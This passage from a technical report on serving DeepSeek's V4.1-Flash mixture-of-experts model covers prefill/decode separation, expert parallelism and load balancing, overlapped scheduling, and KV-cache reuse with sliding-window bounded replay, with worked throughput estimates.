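The delay also spreads from chip to chip. The chips that run a mixture-of-experts model exchange data in every layer, so if one is busy with a prompt, the others have to wait for it before continuing their answers. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes this problem in SGLang, along with a related one in DeepEP, the library that carries the data. DeepEP's prefill mode moves large and varying amounts of data, while its decode mode reserves a fixed amount of memory and keeps each exchange short. A group of chips can't use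 both modes at the same time, but separate groups for prefill and decode can each use the mode that suits them.

To transfer a KV cache in SGLang, the prefill and decode machines first set up a connection. The decode machine then reserves memory for the cache before signaling the prefill machine to start on the prompt, so there is always room for the cache when it is ready. The prefill machine sends the cache while continuing with other work.

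The fastest transfers let the network card read and write the chips' memory directly. Otherwise each machine has to copy the cache through its main memory, and DoNews' *曦望完成适配月之暗面Mooncake， 破解KVCache 高速搬运难题* warns that a slow transfer can cancel out the benefit of separation. V4.1-Flash makes this unlikely. At 50 GB per second, the speed of a 400-gigabit network card, the cache for an 8,000-token prompt takes about 0.14 milliseconds to send, and the cache for a million tokens takes 18. Qwen2.5-7B would need 9 milliseconds for the 8,000 tokens. If transfers are slow anyway, perhaps because many of them compete for the same card, the symptom is an unusually long gap between the first and second tokens of an answer. (Some engines hold back the first token until the transfer ends, and then the delay appears in the time to the first token.)

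The operator also has to choose how many machines each phase gets. LMSYS ran an older DeepSeek model on machines with eight H100s and measured 52,300 input tokens per second per machine in prefill and 22,300 output tokens per second per machine in decode. At those speeds, a request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens takes 0.038 seconds on a prefill machine and 0.022 seconds on a decode machine, so the operator needs 1.7 prefill machines for every decode machine. If the answers grow to 4,000 tokens, the operator needs 4.7 decode machines for every prefill machine.

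No fixed ratio of prefill to decode chips suits both kinds of traffic, so DeepSeek's service adjusts the ratio automatically. The release doesn't include the code for separating prefill from decode, so a DeepInfer user would have to adjust the ratio by hand, as Alibaba Cloud customers do when they deploy DeepSeek-R1. A small operator also has less freedom than DeepSeek, because it can add prefill capacity eight chips at a time but decode capacity only in groups of 64.

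If there are too few prefill machines, prompts queue and the decode machines run partly empty batches. If there are too few decode machines, their batches grow and each user's answer slows down. How long requests wait at each stage is a better guide to which phase is short of machines than the time to the first token. In SGLang's scheme, a prompt can't start until a decode machine has room for it, so a shortage of either kind delays the first token.

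Once the phases are separate, they can use different chips. 凤凰网 describes a white paper of November 2026 in which two Chinese companies, Hygon and Qingcheng Jizhi, assign prefill to Hygon's chips and keep scarce high-end chips for decode. By the companies' own figures, this gives more than three times the performance for the same investment. DeepInfer doesn't run on Hygon chips, but a Chinese company with a few Blackwell chips could try something similar with Ascend, if it can move the KV cache from one kind of chip to the other.

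DeepSeek's third group of chips handles images. Before prefill starts, these chips run a separate part of the model that converts each image into a form the rest of the model can process. The benefit of separating this work depends on the traffic. In Nvidia's measurements, which PyTorchKR's *E-P-D 분리 서빙* (2026) summarises, the separation reduced the time to the first token by up to 93% in some conditions and made the service slower in others. A company that receives few images can probably leave this work on the prefill chips.

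### How widely to spread the experts

Expert parallelism (EP) divides the experts among a group of chips. At EP64, for example, 64 chips share the 384 experts in each layer of the model, so each chip holds six experts per layer. DeepSeek generally uses EP2 to EP8 for prefill and EP64 to EP128 for decode, according to 郑佳美.

박정환 notes that DeepInfer uses data parallelism for attention, so every chip has a full copy of the attention weights and handles its own set of requests. After attention in each layer, DeepEP carries the tokens' data to the experts and back. The older alternative is tensor parallelism, which cuts each matrix into pieces so that all the chips work on every token. According to vLLM, tensor parallelism is a poor fit for earlier DeepSeek models because several chips would have to store the same compressed KV cache.

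The table below estimates how spreading the experts over more chips affects decode. The total and active parameter counts of V4.1-Flash imply about 35 million parameters per expert. The table assumes that each parameter takes half a byte, and that each chip reads 8,000 GB per second, as a B200 does, while generating 32 answers at once. It also assumes that tokens spread evenly at random over the experts.

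| Spread | Experts per chip in each layer | Expert weights per chip | Time to read them all | Average tokens per expert | Other chips that receive each token's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EP2 | 192 | 136 GB | 17 ms | 1 | 1.0 |
| EP8 | 48 | 34 GB | 4.3 ms | 4 | 3.9 |
| EP64 | 6 | 4.3 GB | 0.53 ms | 32 | 5.7 |
| EP128 | 3 | 2.1 GB | 0.27 ms | 64 | 5.9 |

When batches are large enough, a group of chips reads all 272 GB of expert weights once per step, regardless of how many chips are in the group. Each step produces 256 tokens at EP8 and 2,048 at EP64, so the group reads an eighth as much data per token at EP64. Each chip also has 30 GB more free memory at EP64, enough for the caches of about 33 million tokens.

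The gain shrinks as the group grows. EP128 saves only another quarter of a millisecond per step. At that size, the experts are a small part of what each chip reads, because each chip also reads its own copy of the roughly 7.5 billion parameters outside the 384 experts.

Communication also increases. From EP8 to EP64, the number of other chips that each token's data has to reach rises by almost half. Each layer needs one exchange to send the data and another to return the results, so 40 layers need 80 exchanges per step. If each exchange had a fixed delay of only 10 microseconds, the delays would add up to 0.8 milliseconds, longer than it takes to read the expert weights. The delay may be much longer over an ordinary network, which is presumably why DeepSeek runs decode on supernodes. EP64 may therefore help a company with ordinary eight-chip machines less than it helps DeepSeek.

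An engine can hide part of this delay by splitting the batch in half and computing one half while the other half's data is in transit. LMSYS did this in SGLang, following DeepSeek's design. But the chip then has to read its expert weights twice, once for each half, so during decode the method makes sense only with large batches.

A profiler, which records how long each operation takes, can show whether the experts are spread across a suitable number of chips for the traffic. If the chips spend most of each step exchanging data, the group has too many chips or the network is too slow. If they spend most of it reading each expert's weights to process only a few tokens, the operator needs larger batches or more chips in the group.

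Prefill doesn't need a wide spread. If each chip is processing an 8,000-token prompt, an expert gets 250 tokens on average at EP2 and 1,000 at EP8. Chips already use each expert weight they read for hundreds of tokens, so a wider spread would save little time. It would also add far more traffic than in decode, since each chip has thousands of tokens to send instead of 32. At EP8 or below, all traffic between chips stays inside one machine. EP2 sends the least data but leaves little spare memory, as 136 GB of expert weights fill about three quarters of a B200's memory.

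A wide group is also more fragile. If one chip fails at EP64, the group loses six experts in every layer and can't continue normally unless other chips have copies of them. At EP8, a failure stops only eight chips. An operator comparing the two should count the chip hours lost to failures as well as the throughput when every chip is working.

### The smallest efficient deployment

Riley describes the smallest deployment that DeepSeek calls efficient. It uses 64 chips for prefill, equivalent to eight ordinary machines, and 64 for decode. The decode chips form a single group at EP64, the narrowest spread DeepSeek uses for that phase. The equal split probably reflects DeepSeek's own traffic, in which stored caches save the prefill chips much of their work. A company without stored caches may need more than 64 prefill chips to keep the same decode group busy.

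LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes another cluster of this size, which ran Moonshot's Kimi K2 model on 128 H200 chips. It also processed prompts and generated text on separate chips, and spread the model's experts across many chips.

The model can run on far fewer chips. At half a byte per parameter, its experts fit easily into one machine with eight B200s. Small deployments can also separate prefill from decode. vLLM's *Prefill-Decode Disaggregation (DeepSeek)* explains how to run DeepSeek-R1 on four Huawei servers, two for each phase. In these smaller layouts, however, each chip spends more time reading weights for every token it produces.

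DeepSeek's minimum is efficient only with enough traffic. The EP64 row of the table assumes about 2,000 answers in progress at once. If there are only 200 at night, an expert gets about three tokens on average, so the chips still read nearly all the expert weights at each step, and the cost per token can be up to ten times as high. Eight chips would serve those 200 users more slowly but much more cheaply.

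A company should therefore count the answers in progress at both quiet and peak hours before it rents 128 chips. Daily token totals can be misleading, because a service with most of its traffic in three busy hours may have the same total as one with steady traffic.

### When some experts are more popular than others

In practice, some experts receive many more tokens than others, unlike the even spread assumed in the table above. A chip with a heavily used expert takes longer to finish a layer, and every other chip in the group has to wait for its results.

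The problem gets worse as the group grows, because each chip holds fewer experts and the differences between them average out less. Suppose one expert gets four times the average number of tokens and the others get about the average. At EP8, its chip holds 48 experts and has only 6% more work than normal. At EP64 the chip has 50% more, and at EP128 it has twice the normal amount.

DeepSeek's Expert-Parallel Load Balancer (EPLB) reduces this imbalance. It uses statistics on how many tokens each expert receives to calculate a better arrangement. It can copy popular experts onto other chips and put a fairly popular expert on the same chip as rarely used ones. The operator decides how many extra copies to allow. LMSYS gives the example of an older DeepSeek model with 256 experts per layer, where 32 extra copies bring the total to 288.

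For example, four chips might share eight experts, A to H, with a batch that sends 1,000 tokens to the experts. A gets 400, C 150, E 120, B 100, F 80, G 60, D 50 and H 40. Without copies, each chip has two experts. If the operator allows four copies, each chip has room for three.

| Chip | Experts without copies | Tokens | Experts with copies | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 500 | A, E, H | 260 |
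| 2 | C, D | 200 | A, B, D | 250 |
| 3 | E, F | 200 | A, C, F | 255 |
| 4 | G, H | 100 | A, C, G | 235 |

Without copies, all four chips have to wait for chip 1 to process 500 tokens. Moving experts between chips wouldn't help much, because expert A alone has 400. With A on every chip and C on two, the slowest chip processes 260 tokens. If time is proportional to the number of tokens, the layer takes about half as long.

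LMSYS measures the imbalance by dividing the chips' average computation time in a layer by the slowest chip's time. A perfectly even load gives 1. In the example, the ratio is 250/500, or 0.5, without copies and 250/260, or 0.96, with them. Average chip utilization can hide this problem because a chip waiting for data may still count as busy.

With the copies, each chip in the example has to store three experts instead of two and read 50% more weights. This matters little in prefill, where arithmetic takes most of the time. In decode, reading an expert's weights may take longer than processing its few tokens, so the number of tokens predicts the time less reliably. For V4.1-Flash at EP64, one extra expert per chip in each layer would raise the reading time from 0.53 to 0.62 milliseconds. The copies are worthwhile only if a more even load saves more time than this adds.

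They can also become outdated. Suppose the operator calculates the arrangement from daytime programming questions, and in the evening A and G swap loads, so that A receives 60 tokens and G receives 400. Chip 4 must now process 490 tokens, and the ratio falls to 0.51, almost as low as without any copies. The operator then has to run EPLB again on recent statistics. SGLang can do this while the service is running by loading the new experts' weights into the chips' memory in the background before it switches to the new arrangement. Larger batches also help because random variation in expert use matters less with more tokens.

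How much a company gains depends on its scale. Matar (2026), in *Serve MoE Models Better With Workload-Aware Expert Layouts*, tested expert arrangements on eight AMD chips for the networking company DriveNets. Arrangements tailored to particular kinds of work produced 4.9% more tokens than the default and 2.0% more than EPLB, so EPLB gained less than 3% over the default. A small gain is to be expected with only eight chips, and it is little evidence of what EPLB would gain at EP64.

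Some companies are trying to rebalance much faster. Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu's UltraEP system evens out the load in 300 microseconds and reaches 94.3% of the ideal throughput, according to 网易's *300 微秒调平 MoE 专家负载！小红书 UltraEP 逼近 94.3% 理想训推吞吐* (2026). This speed would be most useful to a service whose traffic changes from minute to minute.

### Keeping the chips in step

An even load still doesn't help if the chips are doing different things. In an engine that runs both phases, one chip might start on a new prompt while another continues generating answers. Their exchanges would no longer match, and the whole group could get stuck, with each chip waiting for data the others would never send. Separating the phases removes this danger, but newcomers to DeepInfer will probably start with an engine that runs both.

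To prevent the mismatch, DeepInfer's scheduler checks which chips are ready for prefill before the group switches to it, and then all the chips take the same kind of step. 郑佳美 describes two modes. In ALL mode, the group switches only when all the relevant chips meet the conditions for prefill. In ANY mode, it switches even if only some of the chips have prompts waiting.

Suppose only chip 1 in a group of four has a prompt waiting. ALL mode keeps the group in decode, and the prompt may wait a long time if the other chips get no new requests. ANY mode starts prefill at once, but the other three chips have nothing to process and their users' answers pause. If a prefill step takes 40 milliseconds, the three idle chips lose a total of 120 milliseconds of chip time.

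Each mode has its own trigger interval, which stops the group from switching too often. If ANY mode could start a 40-millisecond prefill step only once every 200 milliseconds, these steps would take up at most a fifth of the time, but the prompt on chip 1 might wait up to 200 milliseconds.

A chip may be unable to process a waiting prompt because it lacks memory for the KV cache or already has as many requests as it can handle. After the vote, each chip therefore tries to schedule its prompts, and the group goes back to decode if none of them succeeds. If only chip 1 succeeds, the others run an empty prefill step, in which they take part in the exchanges without any prompts of their own. DeepInfer can also send some of the coordination messages between the machines' ordinary processors to reduce interference with the chips' work.

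To choose between the modes, an operator can count the empty prefill steps each chip runs and compare the count with prompt wait times. Many empty steps suggest ANY mode is triggering too often, while long waits with few empty steps suggest ALL mode is too strict. If the second check often sends the group back to decode, changing the mode won't help, because the chips are short of cache memory or room for more requests. If a group stops completely without an error message, the operator can instead compare the last step each chip recorded and look for one that entered prefill while the rest were in decode.

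## Scheduling requests so that the chips do not wait

Chips with an even load and matching steps can still be idle between steps. Each server also has an ordinary processor, the CPU, which schedules work for the AI chips (GPUs, in Nvidia's case). If the GPUs have to wait for the CPU before every step, the operator pays for the idle time. DeepInfer's Zero-Overhead Batch Scheduler lets the CPU do most of the scheduling while the GPUs are busy.

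### Where the idle time comes from

In the ordinary decode loop, the CPU and the GPU take turns. Before each step, according to *Unlocking asynchronicity in continuous batching* (2026), the CPU chooses the requests for the batch, updates the table that records where each request's KV cache is, and replaces finished requests with new ones. Then it sends the inputs to the GPU, which runs the model and picks a new token for each request. The CPU needs those tokens to prepare the next batch, so the GPU is idle while the CPU prepares it.

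*Unlocking Asynchronicity in Continuous Batching* also measures the loss in a run where a model with 8 billion parameters generated 8,000 tokens with 32 requests in the batch. The run took 300.6 seconds, and the GPU was idle for 24% of that time, or about 9 milliseconds per step if each request produced 8,000 tokens. Without the waiting, the run would take 228 seconds, so the same GPU could produce 32% more tokens per hour. LMSYS's *SGLang v0.4* (2024) estimates that an unoptimized engine can lose even more, spending up to half its time on CPU work.

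Faster GPU code increases the share of time the GPU sits idle. Suppose the CPU needs 2 milliseconds per step while the GPU waits. If the GPU then needs 20 milliseconds, it is idle for 9% of the time. If better kernels cut the GPU's part to 10 milliseconds, the idle share rises to 17%, and at 5 milliseconds it is 29%. Halving the GPU's part from 10 milliseconds to 5 shortens the whole step only from 12 to 7. Five milliseconds is realistic, since vLLM reports about that much GPU time per step for an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100.

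Spreading the experts across more chips has the same effect. Going from EP8 to EP64 shortens the GPU's step but not the CPU's work. Each delay also wastes more GPU time, because one late CPU holds up all 64 chips.

### Planning one step ahead

According to 郑佳美, DeepInfer's scheduler has the CPU prepare the batch for step N+1 and process the results of an earlier step while the GPU runs step N. The CPU can also queue some of the work for step N+1 on the GPU, so the GPU can start on it as soon as step N ends. Markers in the queue, which Nvidia calls events, keep operations from starting before the data they need is ready.

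The timeline below compares the two methods when each step needs 10 milliseconds of GPU work and 2 milliseconds of CPU work. The CPU takes 1 millisecond to prepare step 2 (P2) and 1 millisecond to record the results of step 1 (R1).

```
Ordinary loop: a new step every 12 ms
CPU  P1                    R1P2                    R2P3
GPU    [===== step 1 =====]    [===== step 2 =====]    [===== step 3 =====]

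Overlapped: a new step every 10 ms
CPU  P1P2                  P3R1                P4R2
GPU    [===== step 1 =====][===== step 2 =====][===== step 3 =====]
```

The GPU now runs 100 steps per second instead of 83, a gain of 20%. An answer that takes 500 steps arrives in 5 seconds instead of 6.

A step takes *g* + *c* in the ordinary loop and max(*g*, *c*) with overlap, where *g* is the GPU's time and *c* is the CPU's. Overlap can therefore at most double the speed, and only when the two times are equal. If the CPU needs 13 milliseconds and the GPU 10, a step takes 13 milliseconds instead of 23, but the GPU is still idle for 3 milliseconds of every step, and faster kernels would not shorten the step. For this reason, 郑佳美 regards "zero overhead" as more a goal than a description.

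The CPU can prepare step 2 before the GPU has finished step 1, even though the last token from step 1 is an input to step 2, because the preparation doesn't depend on which token it is. In SGLang's version, the CPU puts a placeholder in the batch, and the GPU replaces it with the real token, which is already in the GPU's memory.

The start of a run needs special treatment because there are no earlier results to process. The end does too, because the last results may still be waiting when there is no further step to prepare. DeepInfer's Flush function processes those results and closes the requests.

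Planning ahead also wastes a little work. If a request's answer ends at step 1, the CPU finds the end marker only after step 2 has started with that request still in the batch. The engine then throws away the extra output. For an answer of 500 steps, the extra step adds 0.2% to the work. A new request may also wait one step longer to join the batch.

### Keeping track of requests whose results are not in yet

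The harder problem is that the CPU plans with information that is one step old. An error here can make the model process the wrong text, even if the engine does not crash.

#### Unknown lengths

When each step produces exactly one token, the CPU can work out every request's next length by adding one. DeepInfer uses speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes candidate tokens and the main model may accept several of them in one step, so the length can grow by a different amount for each request.

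郑佳美 gives the example of a request with 1,000 cached tokens and three candidates that the GPU is still checking. Not counting the token that the main model adds itself, the length after this step could be anything from 1,000 to 1,003. Suppose the main model accepts two candidates. If the next step used a length of 1,000, attention would miss the two newest tokens, and the model would treat the next token as if it came two places earlier. If the next step used 1,003, attention would include a token that the main model had rejected.

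DeepInfer solves this in two stages. The CPU keeps a count, `total_inflight_tokens`, of the tokens it has sent to the GPU but whose results it has not yet recorded. It adds this count to the request's length when it checks for enough cache memory, so it reserves room for all 1,003 tokens. Once the main model has made its choice, a small program on the GPU changes the length to 1,002 before attention runs. At 890 bytes per token, the unused reservation takes up very little memory.

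Making the correction on the GPU also means that the CPU and GPU don't have to exchange the lengths at every step. It also suits CUDA graphs, Nvidia's name for sequences of kernel launches that an engine records once and replays with a single command. Engines commonly use them because launching kernels individually takes time. V4.1-Flash runs 11 kernels in each of 30 layers during decode, and if the CPU needed 5 microseconds per launch, the 330 launches would take 1.65 milliseconds per step. A graph usually has fixed sizes, so DeepInfer keeps each request's actual length separate from the space the graph allows. SGLang takes a similar approach for DeepSeek's V4 models. According to LMSYS, the CPU supplies only the list of active requests, their lengths and the places for new keys and values, and the GPU calculates the rest during the replay.

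#### Requests that change places

The GPU stores each step's results by row, with one row per request. Requests can finish, join or be displaced by others, so a request may be in a different row in the next batch. For example, if the last batch contained A, B, C and D, and the next one contains A, D, C and a new request, E, then D moves from the fourth row to the second. DeepInfer tracks these changes with a map, called Remap, from the new rows to the old ones.

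| Row in the new batch | Request | Row in the last batch | Candidates accepted in the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | D | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | C | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | E | None, marked as new | None |

Without the map, the GPU would read B's result from row 2 and use it for D. If the main model had accepted one of B's candidates, D's length would then be one token too long.

Other engines handle this differently. AWS's software for running models on Amazon's Trainium chips also remaps requests when their order changes, but AWS classes that step as a fallback to the ordinary, synchronous method. vLLM's *Model Runner V2* gives each request a fixed row in a separate table while it is active, and the GPU collects the rows it needs at each step. This makes requests easier to add and remove.

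#### Memory freed too early

In the ordinary loop, the CPU can free a request's memory as soon as the answer is complete. With overlap, the GPU may still be working on a step that includes the finished request. If the CPU immediately gave that memory to a new request, both requests could use the same part of the cache, and the new request's answer could be wrong.

DeepInfer therefore queues the memory for release and frees it at a fixed point in a later step, a method called DeferredRelease. If the GPU is still copying data, the engine waits for an event confirming that the copy is complete. The memory stays occupied slightly longer as a result. For an agent with a history of 50,000 tokens, this means holding about 45 MB for perhaps a few hundredths of a second more.

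A similar problem arises when the scheduler pauses a request to make room for another. The GPU may return a result for the paused request after the CPU has removed it from the batch. DeepInfer must not use this late result to update the request's token count or cache position as usual, or the request could resume from the wrong place.

### Earlier versions in SGLang and vLLM

SGLang introduced a scheduler with the same name in version 0.4, in December 2024. LMSYS credits the idea to an earlier system, NanoFlow. SGLang's scheduler also runs one batch ahead, and a profiler showed no idle time on the GPU over five consecutive decode steps. Throughput was 1.1 times that of the previous version, which already had an efficient scheduler. The gain was largest for small models and for models split over many chips with tensor parallelism.

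vLLM's developers were slower to adopt the idea. In the forum thread *Dose vllm V1 support asynchronous scheduling?*, a reply explained that they had no plans to add it because the CPU's work mattered little for models with 8 billion parameters or more. It would also have made the code more complex and clashed with speculative decoding. The developers later changed their minds. *V0 Sunset & the Distributed Serving Era*, a history of the project, dates the option to version 0.10.0, on 24 July 2025. It also mentions a known correctness bug in asynchronous scheduling that affected versions 0.10.2 and 0.11.0, so the original worry about complexity was reasonable.

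Combining overlap with speculative decoding took longer. SGLang's plans for the rest of 2025 still included redesigning speculative decoding to work with its overlapped scheduler (SGLang, 2025). vLLM describes its first attempt as fragile because the developers had added overlap to an engine designed without it. They then rewrote that part of the engine so that the GPU reads the accepted candidates directly from its own memory, much as DeepInfer does.

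DeepSeek copied vLLM's code long before vLLM had overlapped scheduling, so DeepSeek's engineers must have added the scheduler later. The name suggests they took the idea from SGLang. DeepInfer's scheduler is therefore not new, and a company using a recent version of SGLang or vLLM already has most of its benefit.

### How much DeepInfer gains

DeepSeek has not published a measured gain for the scheduler. The 6% increase in throughput that 卜淑情 reports comes from checking a variable number of candidates in speculative decoding instead of always checking five. 字母榜 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek开源生产级代码，挑战英伟达基石* that the December update for Huawei chips also improved task scheduling, but the speeds DeepSeek published with the update are for the whole service.

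Results from other engines give only a rough idea of the gain, because it depends heavily on the model. AWS notes that the CPU's work is about the same for small and large models, so it takes up a larger share of the time when the model is small. *Async schedule*, from the documentation of xLLM, another open-source engine, reports 17% more throughput for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. vLLM's rewrite raised throughput by 56% for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters on one of Nvidia's fastest chips, but its developers chose that test to make the CPU's share large. With a much larger model and speculative decoding, the rewrite cut the time per token by 6.3%. Both vLLM figures compare the new code with an older version that already supported overlap, so they don't show the full gain over the ordinary loop.

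董道力 (2026), in *DeepSeek把成为斩杀线的本事也开源了*, reports that DeepSeek's service generates 230 tokens per second, or one every 4.3 milliseconds. If each step produces three tokens on average, a step takes about 13 milliseconds. Hiding 2 milliseconds of CPU work would then raise decode throughput by roughly 15%, and hiding half a millisecond would raise it by roughly 4%. Prefill would gain much less, because 2 milliseconds is under 1% of the 360 milliseconds a prompt takes in the earlier A100 example.

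An operator can better judge the scheduler's effect by running the same prompts with it on and off, since 郑佳美's description implies that it is optional. A profiler will show whether gaps remain between GPU steps when the scheduler is on. If they do, the CPU's work probably takes longer than the GPU's, and a faster CPU or fewer other programs on the server would help more than faster kernels. Jobs that require answers in a fixed format need a separate test. Which tokens the format allows next depends on the token the model has just produced, so the CPU may be able to do less work in advance.

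## Storing and reusing work already done on a prompt

When two requests begin with the same text, called the prefix, prefix caching lets the engine load the stored KV cache for that text and run prefill only on the rest. Without it, the engine would recompute the keys and values for earlier messages at every turn of a conversation, which wastes money even when the chips are kept busy.

A new prompt has to match the stored one from the first token. Above the lowest layer, a token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it, so one change near the top of a prompt makes everything stored after it useless. An application that puts the current time in its first line can't reuse anything beyond that line. Moving the time to the end of the prompt avoids this.

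### What a 20-turn session saves

Suppose an agent's first prompt has 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and code. In each turn the model writes 500 tokens, perhaps a command, and a tool returns 1,500 tokens of results. Each prompt is 2,000 tokens longer than the last, but only the tool's 1,500 tokens need prefill, because decode has already produced keys and values for the model's 500.

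| Turn | Tokens in the prompt | Tokens to process with a cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 28,000 | 1,500 |
| 20 | 48,000 | 1,500 |
| All 20 turns | 580,000 | 38,500 |

The cache supplies 93% of prompt tokens (the hit rate), which cuts the number of tokens processed in prefill by a factor of 15.

Real sessions can be longer. In AgentX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis built from recorded coding sessions, the median session has 43 turns, the median prompt has 142,000 tokens and the median answer has 444 (vLLM, 2026). The hit rate can exceed 96%. If it drops from 96% to 90%, the share of prompt tokens that the chips must process rises from 4% to 10%, which is two and a half times the work. Users notice the difference too, because the time to the first token improves roughly in line with the hit rate, according to tests by the serving project AIBrix (2026).

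### Why V4.1-Flash needs two caches

V4.1-Flash combines two kinds of attention. Global attention can reach the whole text, but each token attends to only the 512 stored entries that a small scoring module, the indexer, ranks highest. Sliding-window attention covers the token itself and the 127 before it. The two lowest layers use only sliding-window attention, and the other 38 use both kinds.

The cache for global attention grows with the length of the text. Only four layers produce entries for it, and the layers above them reuse those entries. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one per token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 288 bytes for 512 four-bit numbers and their scale factors, plus 68 bytes for the indexer's key. At 356 bytes per entry, the total is 890 bytes per token, which matches the figure DeepSeek reports.

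Each layer needs its own sliding-window cache, which has a fixed size. With 40 layers, each storing 128 tokens at 512 one-byte numbers per token, the caches take about 2.6 MB per request.

This second cache makes prefix reuse harder. To continue from some point in a text, the engine needs the global cache up to that point and the window as it was at that point. The global cache of a long text can be reused for any shorter text with the same beginning, but a saved window can be reused only at the position where it was saved.

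DeepSeek's V4 models had the same difficulty. According to LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0*, each V4 layer combines a 128-token window with one of two compressed caches. One cache has an entry for every four tokens, and the layer reads only the best 512 entries. The other has an entry for every 128 tokens, and the layer reads them all. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) notes that the window layers also needed separate rules for cache hits and for deleting old data.

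For V4, DeepSeek saved a copy of the window at the end of each prompt and each answer, and these copies took up nearly half of its stored cache. They would take up an even larger share in V4.1-Flash, where a 2,000-token turn adds 1.8 MB to the global cache and two full copies of the window would add 5.2 MB.

### DeepSeek's two stores

DeepSeek now keeps the two caches in different places. It calls the stored global cache the block cache.

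| | Block cache | Sliding-window cache |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Global entries for the whole prefix | The window at the point where the session paused |
| Location | A separate 3FS storage cluster | A tenth of each machine's main memory |
| Kept for | 3 days for agents, 7 days for chatbots | About 180 seconds |
| After a miss | Prefill for the missing text | Approximate recovery from 128 tokens |

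The 3FS cluster has about 100 PiB (113 million GB) for the block cache, according to DeepSeek figures reported by 卜淑情. At 890 bytes per token, that holds about 126 trillion tokens if the cluster stores only one copy of each entry. The cluster can read up to 10 TiB per second and write about 850 GiB per second.

Peak reads are therefore 12 times peak writes, which fits the way agents work. In the 20-turn session, the engine loads cached entries for 541,500 tokens and stores new entries for 48,500, a ratio of about 11 to 1.

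A smaller company can estimate the storage it needs by multiplying its new tokens per day by the number of days it keeps them and by 890 bytes per token. If it adds 10 billion new tokens a day and keeps them for three days, it needs about 27 TB, which fits on a few solid-state drives.

The window cache can be much smaller because an old window quickly becomes useless. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* explains that a session reuses a window within minutes or not at all, since the next turn produces a new one. The cache therefore fits in the 10% of main memory that DeepSeek reserves for it. 卜淑情 gives a hit rate above 98% for this cache.

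A miss happens when a session pauses for too long, for example while an agent runs a ten-minute test suite or a person leaves a chat for lunch. The block cache still has the global entries but no longer has the window.

### Recovering the window from 128 tokens

To continue such a session, the engine has to rebuild the window. The model has 40 layers in two halves of 20, which DeepSeek calls the encoder and the decoder. A stored conversation needs only the encoder's window.

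Exact recovery requires far more than 128 tokens. In the lowest layer, the keys and values of the last 128 tokens depend only on those tokens. In the second layer, they depend on the first layer's output, which for the earliest of the 128 tokens requires the 127 tokens before it. Each further layer adds another 127 tokens. The total for 20 layers is 128 + 19 × 127 = 2,541 tokens, which DeepSeek simplifies to layers times window length, or 20 × 128 = 2,560. Rebuilding the windows of all 40 layers exactly would take about 5,120.

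Sliding-window attention (SWA) Bounded Replay recomputes only the last 128 tokens and ignores the window before them. If the replay starts at position *s*, a token at position *i* attends to positions no earlier than max(*s*, *i* − 127).

If the stored text has 50,000 tokens, the replay starts at token 49,873. Within the window, that token attends only to itself, while in a full computation it would also attend to the 127 tokens before it. Token 50,000 attends to all 128 tokens in its window, but above the lowest layer the keys and values it uses are slightly wrong because the replayed tokens before it had incomplete windows.

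Two things probably limit the damage. The replayed tokens can still access information from earlier text through the exact global cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also cites research showing that, in practice, sliding windows carry information over much shorter distances than the number of layers would allow.

The engine processes the 128 tokens together with the new part of the prompt, which restores the window without changing the stored global entries. But the new tokens' entries do go into the block cache, so small errors can stay there for days. The same prompt can also produce slightly different results depending on where the cached part ended.

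In the example session, a miss raises the encoder's work for one turn from 1,500 tokens to 1,628 with bounded replay. Exact recovery would raise it to 4,060.

But at DeepSeek's hit rate, few requests need either method. If 2% of requests miss, exact recovery adds an average of 51 tokens per request, or about 3% in this example. A company that distrusts the approximation could use exact recovery with little extra work if its memory pool is equally good. Bounded replay would save much more work for a company with no such pool, which would have to rebuild the window at every turn.

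### Skipping the decoder for most of the prompt

DeepSeek also uses this shortcut in every prefill, even when nothing is cached. In an ordinary model, every prompt token must pass through all the layers, because each layer computes keys and values from its own intermediate results. In V4.1-Flash, the decoder's global entries come from the output of the last encoder layer instead. After a token has passed through the 20 encoder layers, one more small calculation produces everything the decoder's global attention will need from it.

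Prefill could stop there if not for the decoder's window. Each decoder layer computes its window from its own results, and the model needs that window to generate the first tokens of the answer. DeepSeek therefore runs the last 128 prompt tokens through the decoder and excludes earlier tokens from their window.

The table below shows the saving for a 10,000-token prompt with nothing in the cache. One unit of work is one token going through one layer, although the layers don't all take the same amount of computation.

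| Method | Encoder | Decoder | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens go through all layers | 200,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 | None |
| Exact window in the decoder (2,560 tokens) | 200,000 | 51,200 | 251,200 | 37% |
| Bounded replay in the decoder (128 tokens) | 200,000 | 2,560 | 202,560 | 49% |

This agrees with DeepSeek's statement that the method nearly halves prefill computation. Most of the saving comes from the model's design, and the approximation adds only 12 percentage points for a long new prompt.

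The approximation matters more for agents. With 1,500 new tokens after a long cached history, an exact decoder window would still need 2,560 tokens, so the exact method would take more computation than sending the 1,500 new tokens through all 40 layers. Bounded replay reduces the work by 46% here. Over the 20-turn session, prefix caching and decoder replay together reduce the work from 23.2 million units to 0.82 million, a factor of 28.

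Measured gains are smaller. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026) reports that SGLang's version, tested with batches of eight 8,000-token prompts, raised prefill throughput by a factor of 1.56 on eight H200 chips and 1.37 on four GB300s. SGLang runs 21 layers over the whole prompt instead of 20, which limits the possible gain to a factor of about 1.88. Communication between chips and other fixed overhead probably account for much of the remaining gap. They take up a larger share of the time on faster chips, which would explain the lower figure for the GB300.

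박정환 found in the repository that DeepInfer includes bounded replay. Operators can benefit from the decoder version immediately, but the encoder version is useful only if they have a store of global entries to resume from.

### Evidence on answer quality

DeepSeek says the loss of quality is negligible for both uses but publishes no scores. For the decoder version, it also simulated the replay during post-training so that the model could adapt to the approximation.

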